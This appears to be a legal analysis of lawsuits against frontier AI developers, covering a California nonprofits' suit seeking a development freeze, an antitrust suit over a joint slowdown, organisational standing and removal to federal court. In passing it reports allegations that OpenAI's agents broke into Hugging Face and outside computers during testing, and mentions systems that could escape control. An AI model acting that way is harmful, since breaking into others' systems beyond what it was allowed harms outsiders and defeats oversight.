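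Relating the cases would put them before the same judge, who would rule on whether unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance, but each case would keep its own parties, claims and trial. The judge could also order joint hearings, a joint trial or full consolidation under section 1048 of the Code of Civil Procedure. In a separate procedure called coordination, a party can petition the Judicial Council to have similar cases in different California counties handled together. Coordination would matter only if somebody filed a similar case in another county, such as Los Angeles, and it could not include the suits in Florida or the eight other states.

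The nonprofits would probably welcome a shared judge, because the state's evidence would make their fears look less speculative. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have good reason to object, since they are not defendants in California's case and would not want a judge to form a view of the industry from OpenAI's record. Bonta might object too, because a dispute over a freeze on five developers could slow his narrower case against OpenAI.

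A settlement between Bonta and OpenAI could also hurt the nonprofits' case. In *Citizens for Open Access to Sand and Tide v. Seadrift Association* (1998), the California Court of Appeal held that a settlement with public agencies over beach access barred a citizens' group from suing later over the same public right. OpenAI could argue that the nonprofits are likewise asserting public rights that the attorney general has already settled. The nonprofits would answer that Bonta never litigated their demand for a freeze. Even if OpenAI's argument succeeded, it would protect only OpenAI.

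### The suit over slowing down

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together for safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Meta is not a defendant. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that a slowdown gives them less for their money. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* quotes in its title the phrase the companies allegedly used for their plan.

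Plaintiffs usually bring such claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own for almost any reason, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break the law, because customers lose the benefit of competition between them.

Plaintiffs often struggle to prove a secret agreement. In this case the executives spoke publicly on the same day, but supporting an idea on social media is not obviously a commitment to do anything. The companies could also argue that they were asking for government rules, and the US Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Amodei had asked the government to mediate or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

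Altman's reply is less helpful to that defence. He welcomed federal safety rules but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin the work of giving the public confidence in AI safety. That work need not involve slowing development, but the subscribers will presumably read his statement as covering a slowdown too.

A good motive may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The companies could reply that agreeing on safety tests is very different from banning price competition, though that argument is stronger for shared testing standards than for a shared limit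 on capability.

The subscribers also face the difficulty of showing that an agreement harmed them. A week after they sued, OpenAI paused training, and three days later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI attributes the pause to a security incident and the cancellation to its own tests, though both decisions could look like part of the slowdown. None of the four companies immediately replied to the Associated Press about the suit. Federal rules give a defendant that waives formal service 60 days to respond, so the companies might not have filed their first motions until mid-November or later.

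OpenAI's pause therefore has a different legal meaning in each case. In Florida it is evidence of responsibility. The nonprofits could present it as proof that OpenAI can stop when it wants to, and the subscribers could present it as proof that OpenAI carried out an illegal agreement. Pusateri's emphasis on what companies "do ourselves" suits both defences, since a company acting alone has made no agreement with its rivals.

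Each developer could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by stopping on its own. But a developer that stops alone gives its rivals time to pass it, which is why Amodei wanted them to act together. An order against all five would keep them from passing one another, but developers outside the case could still pass them.

### Whether a settlement could freeze development

If the nonprofits win a contested injunction, obeying it should carry little antitrust risk. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who complied with a city's rent ceiling had not made an agreement under the Sherman Act, because the city had imposed the limit on them. A judge who ordered five unwilling companies to stop development would similarly be imposing a limit on them. The companies would be safer still if each had opposed the order, since subscribers might otherwise claim that the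 companies had arranged to lose.

A settlement is riskier because the companies would choose its terms. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that drug companies can violate antitrust law by settling a patent lawsuit in a way that keeps a competitor off the market. A judge's approval would not necessarily protect the developers. The Court explained in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that the obligations in a consent decree, a settlement entered as a court order, come from the parties' agreement. If all five developers signed one document promising not to build better models, the subscribers could call it a clearer agreement than anything posted on 12 September.

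The companies could reduce the danger by negotiating separately and making promises that did not depend on what their rivals did. But few would sign on those terms, because each developer would want to know that the others were stopping too. If its promise were conditional on theirs, the deal would look like a bargain between competitors. Safety rules that left each company free to compete would be easier to defend than a cap on capability.

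Settling with a state would carry less antitrust risk than settling with a nonprofit. In 1998 the large tobacco companies settled with most American states on terms that critics said restricted competition. In *Sanders v. Brown* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a smoker's antitrust challenge, holding that the companies' negotiations with the states counted as protected petitioning. A settlement with the nonprofits alone would not have that protection, because they are private plaintiffs. If Bonta joined a settlement with all five developers, the companies would have a much stronger defence against an antitrust claim, but he has sued only one of them.

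OpenAI would take less antitrust risk by accepting Florida's invitation on its own than it took by welcoming Amodei's, because a promise from one company to one state is not an agreement among competitors. Its reluctance to make such a promise probably has more to do with concern about losing ground to rivals, or about letting a state supervise its research, than with antitrust law.

### What to expect in the nonprofits' case

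OpenAI may well try to move this case to federal court, as it did in Florida. The judge there rejected its argument, but the attempt kept the case out of state court for much of the summer. The nonprofits rely mainly on state nuisance law rather than a federal privacy statute, so OpenAI would need a different argument.

OpenAI may also raise a free speech defence. It has invoked the First Amendment in a federal suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That case is about a chatbot's responses to a user. The nonprofits also want to stop training, which happens before the public sees any of a model's output, so the defence may be weaker against that demand.

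OpenAI's most frequent public complaint, made to both Florida and the eight states, is that policy should cover the whole industry and not just one company. That complaint will be harder to reuse in this case because the nonprofits have sued five developers, so OpenAI can't say they singled it out. It can still say that a lawsuit is the wrong way to regulate an industry, or that other American and Chinese developers would carry on.

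These cases give much less basis for predicting how the other defendants will respond. Anthropic, Google and SpaceX are co-defendants with OpenAI only in the antitrust suit, where they have good reason to argue that they compete hard. Meta is not a defendant in any of the cases. OpenAI's record also does not indicate how a judge would rule on a freeze, because the only reported decision on a disputed legal question in the Florida case was about which court should hear it. A ruling on Florida's motion would be more informative, but it would not bind a judge in San Francisco, and it would concern a state enforcing its own laws rather than a suit by four private groups.

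## Whether these nonprofits may sue

The companies can argue at the outset that these four groups have no right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The nonprofits say they lost staff time and other resources they had planned to use elsewhere. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, so the groups have a good chance of surviving a demurrer on this point, at least against OpenAI. A federal court would probably reject the same claim.

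### What the statute requires

Until 2004, anybody could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public, even over a practice that hadn't affected them. Critics complained that lawyers were filing frivolous suits against small businesses without representing anyone who had lost anything. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which rewrote section 17204 of the Business and Professions Code. A private plaintiff must now show an "injury in fact" and a loss of money or property that the unfair competition caused. Public prosecutors don't have to show a loss, so Bonta avoids this dispute in his own case against OpenAI.

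The loss can be very small, but it must be the plaintiff's own. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labelled as American-made, the California Supreme Court required only an "identifiable trifle" of economic injury. The same court held in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that an organisation cannot rely on its members' losses, so Public Citizen could not sue over a member's stolen data.

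The loss must also already have happened. OpenAI argued this in an earlier case, in a brief reprinted as HackerNoon's *The OpenAI Case*. It cited a 2017 ruling that Yahoo users who faced a risk of future costs after data breaches had not yet lost money or property. The nonprofits therefore need to base standing on what they have already spent because of the catastrophe they fear, not on the catastrophe itself.

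Their argument has four premises:

1. The companies' conduct threatens a mission that the group already had.
2. The group spent staff time or money responding to the threat.
3. That spending is an economic loss.
4. The companies' conduct caused the loss.

According to ABC News, the plaintiffs say they diverted resources to address harms threatened by each company's models. EconoTimes mentions this allegation only for Irreplaceable Education Fund.

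### The Aetna decision

Justice Evans wrote the California Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023). The association represents more than 37,000 doctors. Aetna, a health insurer, had begun pressing doctors in its network not to refer patients to out-of-network providers, and had threatened to drop some who did. The association was not Aetna's customer or competitor, and the policy did not apply to it.

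The association's general counsel estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors, dealing with Aetna on doctors' behalf and asking two state agencies to intervene. Aetna objected that the association would have paid these employees the same salaries anyway. The court answered that every organisation has limited resources, so when employees leave one project for another, the organisation loses the value of the work they would otherwise have done. After this decision, the nonprofits should have little trouble showing that diverted staff time counts as an economic loss.

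Aetna also argued that the association had caused its own loss by choosing to oppose the policy. The court disagreed because that choice was foreseeable, since doctors were likely to alert the state's most prominent medical association and the association was likely to help them.

The ruling covers only organisations that have a genuine mission predating the dispute and whose spending is independent of the lawsuit. The US Chamber of Commerce had warned the court that a lawyer who wanted to sue travel agencies could found a group for "transparency" in travel, hire one employee, and a few weeks later "divert" that person to writing letters to the agencies. The court thought such a group might well fail to qualify, because it would struggle to show any real purpose apart from suing.

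Lawyers saw at once that the decision mattered. Appellate specialists announced it in At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023). In *Batten down the hatches*, Ball, Billeci and Vogt predicted a "seismic shift" in UCL litigation. All three worked at Jones Day, a firm that often defends companies, so they had some reason to stress the decision's risks. The court decided only that the doctors' association had enough evidence of standing to take the question to trial.

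### Ordinary work or a diversion

The nonprofits must show that their mission predates the dispute and that they diverted staff from other work to pursue the dispute. A group that has always campaigned against AI risk can easily prove the first, but the companies will ask what work it diverted its staff from.

Public Citizen has good evidence of an existing interest in AI. In September 2025, more than a year before the lawsuit, it urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject a plan for OpenAI's nonprofit to take a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company, according to its own list. It complained about the federal government's use of Grok in October 2025, and in November 2025 it demanded that OpenAI withdraw its video tool Sora 2. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* quotes JB Branch, the group's director of federal AI governance and technology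 policy.

The companies can use the same record to argue that responding to AI is part of Public Citizen's normal work. If Branch spent August writing about the Hugging Face break-in, it is hard to see what Public Citizen lost. Its claim would be stronger if it had moved staff to AI from its other programmes, which include drug prices, health care, trade and climate.

The *Aetna* decision helps the nonprofits. The Court of Appeal had ruled against the doctors' association partly because the work was typical of what it did for its members, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. A group can therefore respond in its usual way, with letters and guides, and still suffer a loss. But it must show that it would otherwise have spent the time on something else. For The Alliance for Secure AI, whose whole purpose is AI safety, that would probably mean showing that it dropped one AI project to work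 on another.

The time Heat Initiative spends on chatbots that harm teenagers fits its child-safety mission well, but this lawsuit is about systems that improve themselves, hack outsiders or escape control. Heat Initiative would have to connect its spending to those systems. It could argue that an uncontrollable AI system endangers children along with everyone else, but almost any organisation could say the same about its own members or clients, so a judge might reasonably want a closer connection.

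It is also unclear how far the decision protects groups that only campaign. In *Center for Law and Education v. Department of Education* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a threat to "pure issue-advocacy" was not enough to sue, though the same court later doubted that advocacy could be neatly separated from other work. Evans did not settle the question, because the doctors' association also provided services to its members.

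The nonprofits' best precedent is probably *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), which the California Supreme Court discussed with approval. An animal welfare group had campaigned for California's ban on foie gras. When it found a restaurant still serving the dish, it moved staff from other projects to investigate and then spent months urging local authorities to enforce the ban. The Court of Appeal accepted this as an economic loss. Much like the four nonprofits, that group was trying to stop a practice rather than provide a service.

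### Spending on the lawsuit itself

Money spent preparing a UCL case does not create standing to bring it. In *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), a bail agency paid to investigate an unlicensed company and then used the results in its suit. The Court of Appeal refused to count that cost because the agency had spent the money to gather evidence.

The animal welfare group had also investigated its opponent, even sending someone to dine at the restaurant. Its case came out differently because it used what it learned to press the authorities to act. A judge would have to ask why the nonprofits researched AI incidents. The hours they spent compiling a list of break-ins could count if they did it to warn the public or lobby regulators, but not if they did it for Platkin's firm.

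The timing could make it difficult for the nonprofits to separate research for the lawsuit from their other work. They sued about four months after the July break-in, and some of their research in those months must have gone into the complaint. The doctors' association began responding to Aetna about two years before it sued. Staff calendars and dated publications would help the nonprofits distinguish the two kinds of work. They may not need perfect records, since the doctors' association relied on its lawyer's sworn estimate, but that estimate was only enough to get a trial.

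### A loss from each developer

The nonprofits want the same freeze for all five developers, so they need to show a loss connected to each one. Section 17204 requires the loss to result from "the unfair competition", and the California Court of Appeal held in *Emery v. Visa International* (2002) that a company is liable under the UCL only for practices in which it personally took part. Time spent responding to OpenAI's agents is a loss that OpenAI caused, and it is hard to see how Meta also caused it.

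The evidence varies by company. OpenAI and Anthropic face allegations about specific incidents, and a group could have spent time on each. Public Citizen's letter about Grok, which SpaceX now owns, was about accuracy and bias, which are not among the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful. For Google and Meta, the groups may have to rely on general work about the race to build more capable AI. They could argue that all five companies are in that race and that a guide to its dangers responds to each of them. That argument is plausible, but the connection is weaker than the one between a single insurer's policy and a doctors' guide to that policy.

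The companies can similarly object that the nonprofits' losses came from a different practice than the one they mainly want to stop. The California Supreme Court has said that the loss must come from the practice at the centre of the claim. A group that spent a month on AI hacking can show a loss from hacking, but the nonprofits' main aim is to stop companies from building stronger models. The nonprofits would presumably reply that these are one practice, because the hacking results from companies continuing to build systems they cannot control.

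The four groups don't all need to show standing. Federal courts let a case proceed if one plaintiff has standing for the order requested, as the US Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). California's Supreme Court took a comparable approach to UCL class actions in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), holding that only the representative plaintiffs needed to show a loss. If Irreplaceable proved a loss caused by all five developers, the judge could dismiss the other three groups and still consider the whole freeze. If it proved a loss caused only by OpenAI, and no other group proved one caused by the other four developers, those four could ask to be dismissed.

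The size of a plaintiff's loss does not limit how broad an injunction can be. A plaintiff with standing can seek an injunction that mainly benefits the public without bringing a class action, as the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017). In principle, a few hundred hours of lost staff time could therefore support a request to freeze the research of five of the world's largest AI developers. The nonprofits would still have to win on every other issue, including nuisance law's separate requirement that private plaintiffs show a special injury.

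A defeat on standing might not end the case either. In *Branick v. Downey Savings* (2006), the court allowed UCL plaintiffs to ask to substitute someone with standing. The nonprofits could look for a business that had paid to repair its computers after an AI agent broke in. Its loss would be obvious, but only the developer of that agent would have caused it.

### Why a federal court would probably disagree

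In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations challenged the agency's decisions to loosen restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. According to Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Puts an End to “Resource Drain” Standing*, the associations said they had spent money on their own studies of the drug, petitions to the agency and public education, leaving less for other priorities. The justices unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something that has not otherwise injured it.

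The Court had seemed more willing to let organisations sue in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A fair-housing group sued a landlord whose employees had lied to Black applicants about which flats were vacant. The lies made it harder for the group to provide its counselling service for people looking for homes. Lower courts later allowed many other organisations to sue because they had diverted resources to respond to a defendant's conduct. In 2024 the Court limited *Havens* to cases like it, in which the defendant directly interferes with the group's own activities.

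Suppose that in August 2026 a consumer group moved two salaried employees off a drug-price campaign for a total of 150 hours. They wrote a guide to help hospitals protect their computers from OpenAI's agents and asked state regulators to investigate the company. At $50 an hour, the group diverted $7,500 worth of staff time. A California judge applying *Aetna* would probably accept the $7,500 as a loss caused by OpenAI, provided the group already worked on consumer safety and was not preparing a lawsuit. A federal judge would probably reject it, because the group spent the time on information and advocacy and OpenAI had not interfered with its services.

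If the employees had instead spent those 150 hours gathering evidence for the group's complaint, both judges would reject the claim. But if an OpenAI agent had broken into the group's computers and shut down its advice line, the repair bill should give the group standing in either court.

On the day of the 2024 ruling, Georgia officials filed a *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024) to bring it to the attention of a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the state's voting system. OpenAI has already won a federal dispute over standing against an AI safety advocate. Hunt, a Hawaii resident, sued for public nuisance, among other claims, to stop the company from offering its products in the state until it adopted safety measures. A federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing in September 2025 but allowed Hunt to rewrite four of the five claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI,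 Inc* (2025). Hunt sued as an individual, so the case did not test whether an organisation can base standing on having diverted its resources. Differences between state and federal standing rules also affect whether the companies can keep the November 2026 lawsuit in federal court if they remove it.

The companies may argue in state court that the 2024 ruling undermines *Aetna*. Proposition 64 took its "injury in fact" requirement from federal law, and Evans relied on many federal decisions following *Havens*, some of which would probably come out differently now. The nonprofits can reply that the California court also relied on its own precedents and the wording of section 17204. The court noted that the voters had not adopted the federal rule on tracing an injury to the defendant.

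The San Francisco judge cannot rule for the companies on that argument. Under *Auto Equity Sales v. Superior Court* (1962), California trial courts must follow the state Supreme Court's decisions, even if they suspect that it would now decide differently. The companies can still raise the argument to preserve it for appeal, but only the California Supreme Court could overrule *Aetna*.

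## Whether the case can move to federal court

The companies could easily move the lawsuit to federal court, but they would probably struggle to keep it there. The nonprofits make a single claim under state law, and at least four of the five developers have their headquarters in California. The companies' best argument is probably that they work for the federal government, and a US Supreme Court decision in April 2026 somewhat strengthened that argument. Even if it succeeded, a federal judge who found that the nonprofits lacked federal standing would normally have to send the case back to state court. No news reports of a move to federal court had appeared by early December 2026.

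### Why the companies might want a federal judge

Federal judges serve for life, while San Francisco's state judges serve six-year terms and can face an election, so local opinion may influence state judges more. Federal judges also require a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, a stricter test than California judges apply to a demurrer. Companies often seek federal court for these reasons. After the oil company Chevron won a dispute over removal, E&E News assumed that the industry preferred federal court in *Chevron’s Supreme Court win offers oil industry easier path to friendlier courts*.

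In August 2025 a federal judge refused to send Florida's suit against the social media company Snap back to state court, and in a separate ruling refused to restrict children's use of Snapchat because the Florida law behind the request was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). The same judge had already blocked parts of that law in related litigation, so Snap's success may have depended more on the judge than on being in federal court.

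OpenAI had another motive in Florida, where it was fighting to keep the state's lawsuit away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The nonprofits' case would have no jury, so that motive doesn't apply, but removal would still delay the case. The nonprofits could ask the federal judge for a preliminary injunction, but a judge who doubts that the case belongs in federal court will usually decide that question first.

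### How removal and remand work

A defendant can normally remove a case to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it there. If removed, this case would go to the Northern District of California, the federal trial court for San Francisco. The nonprofits would have 30 days to object to a procedural mistake in the removal, but they could argue at any time before final judgment that the court lacked jurisdiction. A company that had no objectively reasonable basis for removal may have to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs.

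Three grounds for removal are worth testing here, and they come with different rules.

| Ground for removal | Can one served company act alone? | Does a served Californian defendant block it? | Can the company appeal a remand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship of the parties | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Federal question | No | No | Usually not |
| Work for a federal officer | Yes | No | Yes |

### The citizenship of the parties

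Federal courts can hear a dispute under state law if more than $75,000 is at stake and no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant. The amount would not be a problem, since federal judges in California can count what an injunction would cost the defendants. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters, so Anthropic is a citizen of Delaware and California. If even one of the four nonprofits is a citizen of either state, the case can't move to federal court on this ground. Public Citizen has its headquarters in Washington, D.C., but an EconoTimes headline called the plaintiffs "California nonprofits", which may be true of some of the others.

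If the companies got past that obstacle, they would still face the forum-defendant rule. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1441(b)(2), a case cannot be removed based on diversity of citizenship if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Congress allowed removal in diversity cases because a local judge or jury might be biased against outsiders, and a company sued in its home state does not need that protection.

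The word "served" has created a loophole. Proskauer's *Removal Snap to It* explains that in a snap removal, a company watches the state court's records, removes a new case before the plaintiff has formally served any local defendant, and then argues that the rule does not apply yet.

Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered an extreme example in *Order Denying Motion to Remand* (2025). Justin Hayes, who lived in Hawaii, sued vCom Solutions, a former employer in California, on a Friday. vCom removed the case to federal court the following Wednesday, before the state court had given Hayes the papers he needed to serve the company. Illston saw signs of gamesmanship and found Hayes's arguments about the purpose of the rule "thoughtful and well-reasoned", but she kept the case in federal court because most judges in her district read the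 rule literally and she thought litigants needed consistency.

The companies would therefore have a better chance in San Francisco than in the federal district that includes Los Angeles, where judges generally send such cases back to state court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has not decided whether ordinary snap removals are allowed. In *Lauren Casola v. Dexcom, Inc*, a medical device maker had removed three suits before the state court's clerk had finished processing them. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the company's appeals without reaching the question, because federal law bars appeals from most remand orders. Bloomberg Law explained that an appeals court can reach it only if a trial judge refuses a remand and somebody appeals the final judgment, perhaps years later.

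The nonprofits can prevent a snap removal by serving one Californian defendant. If the companies removed the case before then, the nonprofits could still drop the federal case without the judge's permission, as long as no company had filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment. They could then sue again in state court and serve Anthropic the same day, so a snap removal might gain the companies only a few weeks.

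The nonprofits also avoided another route to federal court by not filing a class action. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 lets defendants remove large class actions even if some of the parties share a state, and the forum-defendant rule does not apply to those removals. The nonprofits could seek an order that benefits the public without a class.

### A federal issue inside a state claim

Plaintiffs who rely only on state law can usually stay in state court. The companies may well argue that the First Amendment or a federal statute protects them, but a federal defence does not by itself turn a state claim into a federal one.

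There is a narrow exception, called the *Grable* test after *Grable & Sons Metal Products v. Darue Engineering* (2005). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized a company's land and sold it, and the company sued the buyer under state property law. The case depended on whether the IRS had given the notice that federal tax law required, so the Supreme Court allowed a federal court to hear it. In *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), the Court explained that the federal issue must be necessary to the claim, actually disputed, and important to the federal system as a whole. A federal court must also be able to decide it without upsetting the balance between state and federal courts.

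The UCL lets plaintiffs base a state claim on violations of federal statutes as well as state ones. If the nonprofits argued that AI agents' break-ins were unlawful only because they violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the companies could say that a judge had to interpret a federal statute to decide the claim. But the nonprofits rely mainly on public nuisance, and California has its own law against computer intrusion, section 502 of the Penal Code. If state law can support the same claim, a judge does not need to decide the federal issue.

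Florida gave the same answer in its dispute with OpenAI over removal. The state argued that the children's privacy law was only one of several grounds for its consumer claim and that it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, WQCS reported. The judge held that using a federal law as a ground for a state claim did not give her jurisdiction, according to Mealey's, so OpenAI lost even though it could cite a specific federal statute.

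The companies could instead argue that the whole subject is federal, because a freeze on five leading American developers would affect national security and competition with China. *City of Oakland v. BP* (2020) is a serious obstacle. Oakland and San Francisco had sued five oil companies in state court, claiming that their contribution to climate change was a public nuisance under California law. The oil companies replied that the suits involved energy policy and foreign relations. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the cities had raised an important policy question but held that it was not a substantial question of federal law. A federal judge in San Francisco would have to follow that decision, and the cases are closely similar because both use a public nuisance theory against a whole industry over a global danger.

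If the complaint mistakenly includes an argument that depends on federal law, the companies still might not keep the case in federal court for long, because the nonprofits could delete that argument. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the plaintiff dropped all the federal claims from the complaint after the defendants had moved the case to federal court. The Supreme Court held that the federal court then had to send the case back to state court.

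A company can also move a state claim to federal court through complete preemption. Some federal laws displace state law so thoroughly that a judge treats any claim in the area as federal, even if the plaintiff brings it under state law. Ordinary preemption is much more common but is only a defence. The Supreme Court has recognised complete preemption for just a few statutes, including those on employee benefit plans and interest charged by national banks. Congress had passed no comparable law on AI when the nonprofits sued.

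### What happened when Anthropic removed Reddit's lawsuit

Anthropic has already tried to move a UCL case from the same courthouse to federal court. Reddit sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025 for using bots to copy users' posts as training data for Claude. Reddit made five claims under state law, including breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic removed the case on 3 July, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying, which the federal Copyright Act governs. Anthropic wrote that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change what the suit was about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

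Judge Trina Thompson applied a two-part test, under which the Copyright Act overrides state claims that concern the kind of material copyright covers and protect rights equivalent to those in the Act. Anthropic probably satisfied the first part, since copyright can protect Reddit's posts. Anthropic failed the second because every claim contained an extra element. Reddit alleged that Anthropic had broken the site's rules on access, got around technical barriers, misrepresented what it was doing and interfered with users' privacy, according to Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026). The unfair competition claim survived for the same reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026).

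Thompson also stressed that Anthropic had to prove the case belonged in her court and that any doubt counted against the company. She signed the order on 28 March 2026, and the court entered it two days later. The order decides only where the case should be heard. It relies on Reddit's allegations and does not find that Anthropic broke its contract with Reddit, although some sentences sound like such findings.

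Anthropic had a better argument for removal against Reddit than it would have against the nonprofits. The Copyright Act regulates copying text, so Thompson had to examine closely how each of Reddit's claims differed from a copyright claim. The nonprofits do not allege copying, so the companies would first have to identify a federal law that displaces a claim about dangerous AI. But the nonprofits have no contract with the developers, whereas Reddit could rely on its user agreement to show that its claims were different. Another judge in the district would not have to follow Thompson's order but would probably begin from the same presumption against removal.

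The failed attempt to move Reddit's lawsuit to federal court still kept it out of state court for almost nine months. If a company removed the nonprofits' case on 14 December 2026 and the federal judge took as long, it would return to state court around 10 September 2027. Florida's suit against OpenAI returned much sooner.

### Work for the federal government

A different statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1442, protects federal officers, and private companies acting under them, from hostile state courts. Judges read it more generously than the ordinary removal rules. To use it, a company must have acted under a federal officer, be sued "for or relating to" that work, and have a colorable federal defence, meaning one that is at least arguable. The companies could probably meet the last requirement with a free speech defence.

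The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026) made the second requirement easier to meet. Chevron refined aviation gasoline for the American military during the Second World War. Decades later, a Louisiana parish sued over how the company had drilled for crude oil during the war. Two lower courts had sent the case back to state court because Chevron's refining contract did not specify how to obtain the oil.

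Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that the drilling was closely related to the refining. Making the fuel required crude oil, much of the oil from the field went to Chevron's own refining for the military, and the government had required the vertical drilling that the parish criticised. A company does not have to show that the government ordered or caused the conduct, but the connection cannot be "tenuous, remote, or peripheral". Thomas gave the example of a suit over an oil company's climate change advertising, which would be too weakly connected to the fuel the company had produced for the government decades earlier.

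An AI company could argue that a new frontier model is like the crude oil. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (whose AI business now belongs to SpaceX). The freeze would stop these companies from developing more capable models for anyone, including the government. That argument has some force against the freeze, but much less against the nonprofits' account of past harm, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

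The companies would have more trouble showing that they acted under a federal officer. The parties in Chevron's case did not dispute this point, so the justices assumed it without deciding. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Court held that a company must help the government carry out its duties to qualify, and that obeying very detailed regulations is not enough. The Ninth Circuit applied this strictly to oil companies in *County of San Mateo v. Chevron* (2022), another set of climate suits, and held that ordinary commercial dealings with the government did not qualify. Selling the Pentagon access to a model that millions of people already use looks like an ordinary sale. A company that built a system to military specifications, with officers supervising the work, would have a much better case. The companies would therefore have to disclose enough of their contract terms to persuade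 a judge.

Bloomberg Government's *Thomas Unlocks Doors to Federal Courts for Suits Against Big Oil* (2026) described the *Chevron* ruling as helping private parties "pursuing federal goals", a phrase broader than the statute. President Trump may want American companies to lead in AI, but a company does not act under a federal officer merely by pursuing that goal.

Anthropic sued the Trump administration in 2026, alleging that the government had punished it for refusing to let Claude be used for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, Dawn reported. That makes its position especially awkward, because the nonprofits could cite the suit as evidence that Anthropic makes its own decisions. Anthropic could answer that the dispute was about the limits of work it was already doing for the government.

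SpaceX has had more help from the federal government. In June 2026 the Justice Department cited national security in asking a federal court to dismiss a Clean Air Act suit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres, according to *Justice department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI* (Kolodny, 2026). Similar support in the nonprofits' case could make a judge take the argument more seriously, but it would not prove that a federal officer had directed SpaceX's research.

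Justice Jackson agreed that Chevron should win but would have required a causal link between the company's federal duties and the conduct at issue. The AI companies would probably fail that test, since they would build stronger models even without government customers. They have a reasonable argument on this point under Justice Thomas's looser test.

The companies also have a reason to make the argument even if they expect to lose it. One company could use this ground to move the whole case without its co-defendants' consent, and could appeal if the judge sent the case back to state court. In *BP v. Baltimore* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such an appeal covers every ground for removal the judge rejected, including those a company could not normally appeal. The company could ask for the state case to be paused during the appeal.

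### How a dispute over standing could undo the removal

The companies could have trouble keeping the case in federal court because the nonprofits, whose loss is diverted staff time, probably lack federal standing. Every case in federal court needs a plaintiff with standing, whichever ground the defendants used to move it there. A judge would dismiss a case filed in federal court if the plaintiffs lacked standing, but 28 U.S.C. § 1447(c) requires a judge who lacks jurisdiction over a removed case to send it back to state court. The Ninth Circuit applied that rule to a lack of standing in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016). The case would then return to San Francisco Superior Court, where California's more generous standing rule applies.

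The parties would have to argue against their usual interests about standing. A company that removes a case must prove federal jurisdiction, so it would have to argue that the nonprofits had suffered a real injury. The nonprofits could get the case remanded by pointing out that their own federal standing is weak. They would need to do this without weakening their standing under the UCL, but they could argue that only the federal rule excludes their kind of loss.

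In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), a parking company removed a suit about credit card details on its receipts from state court to federal court, then asked the federal judge to dismiss it because the customers had no standing. The judge did so, but a federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the decision and ordered the case back to state court, more than a year after the company had removed it.

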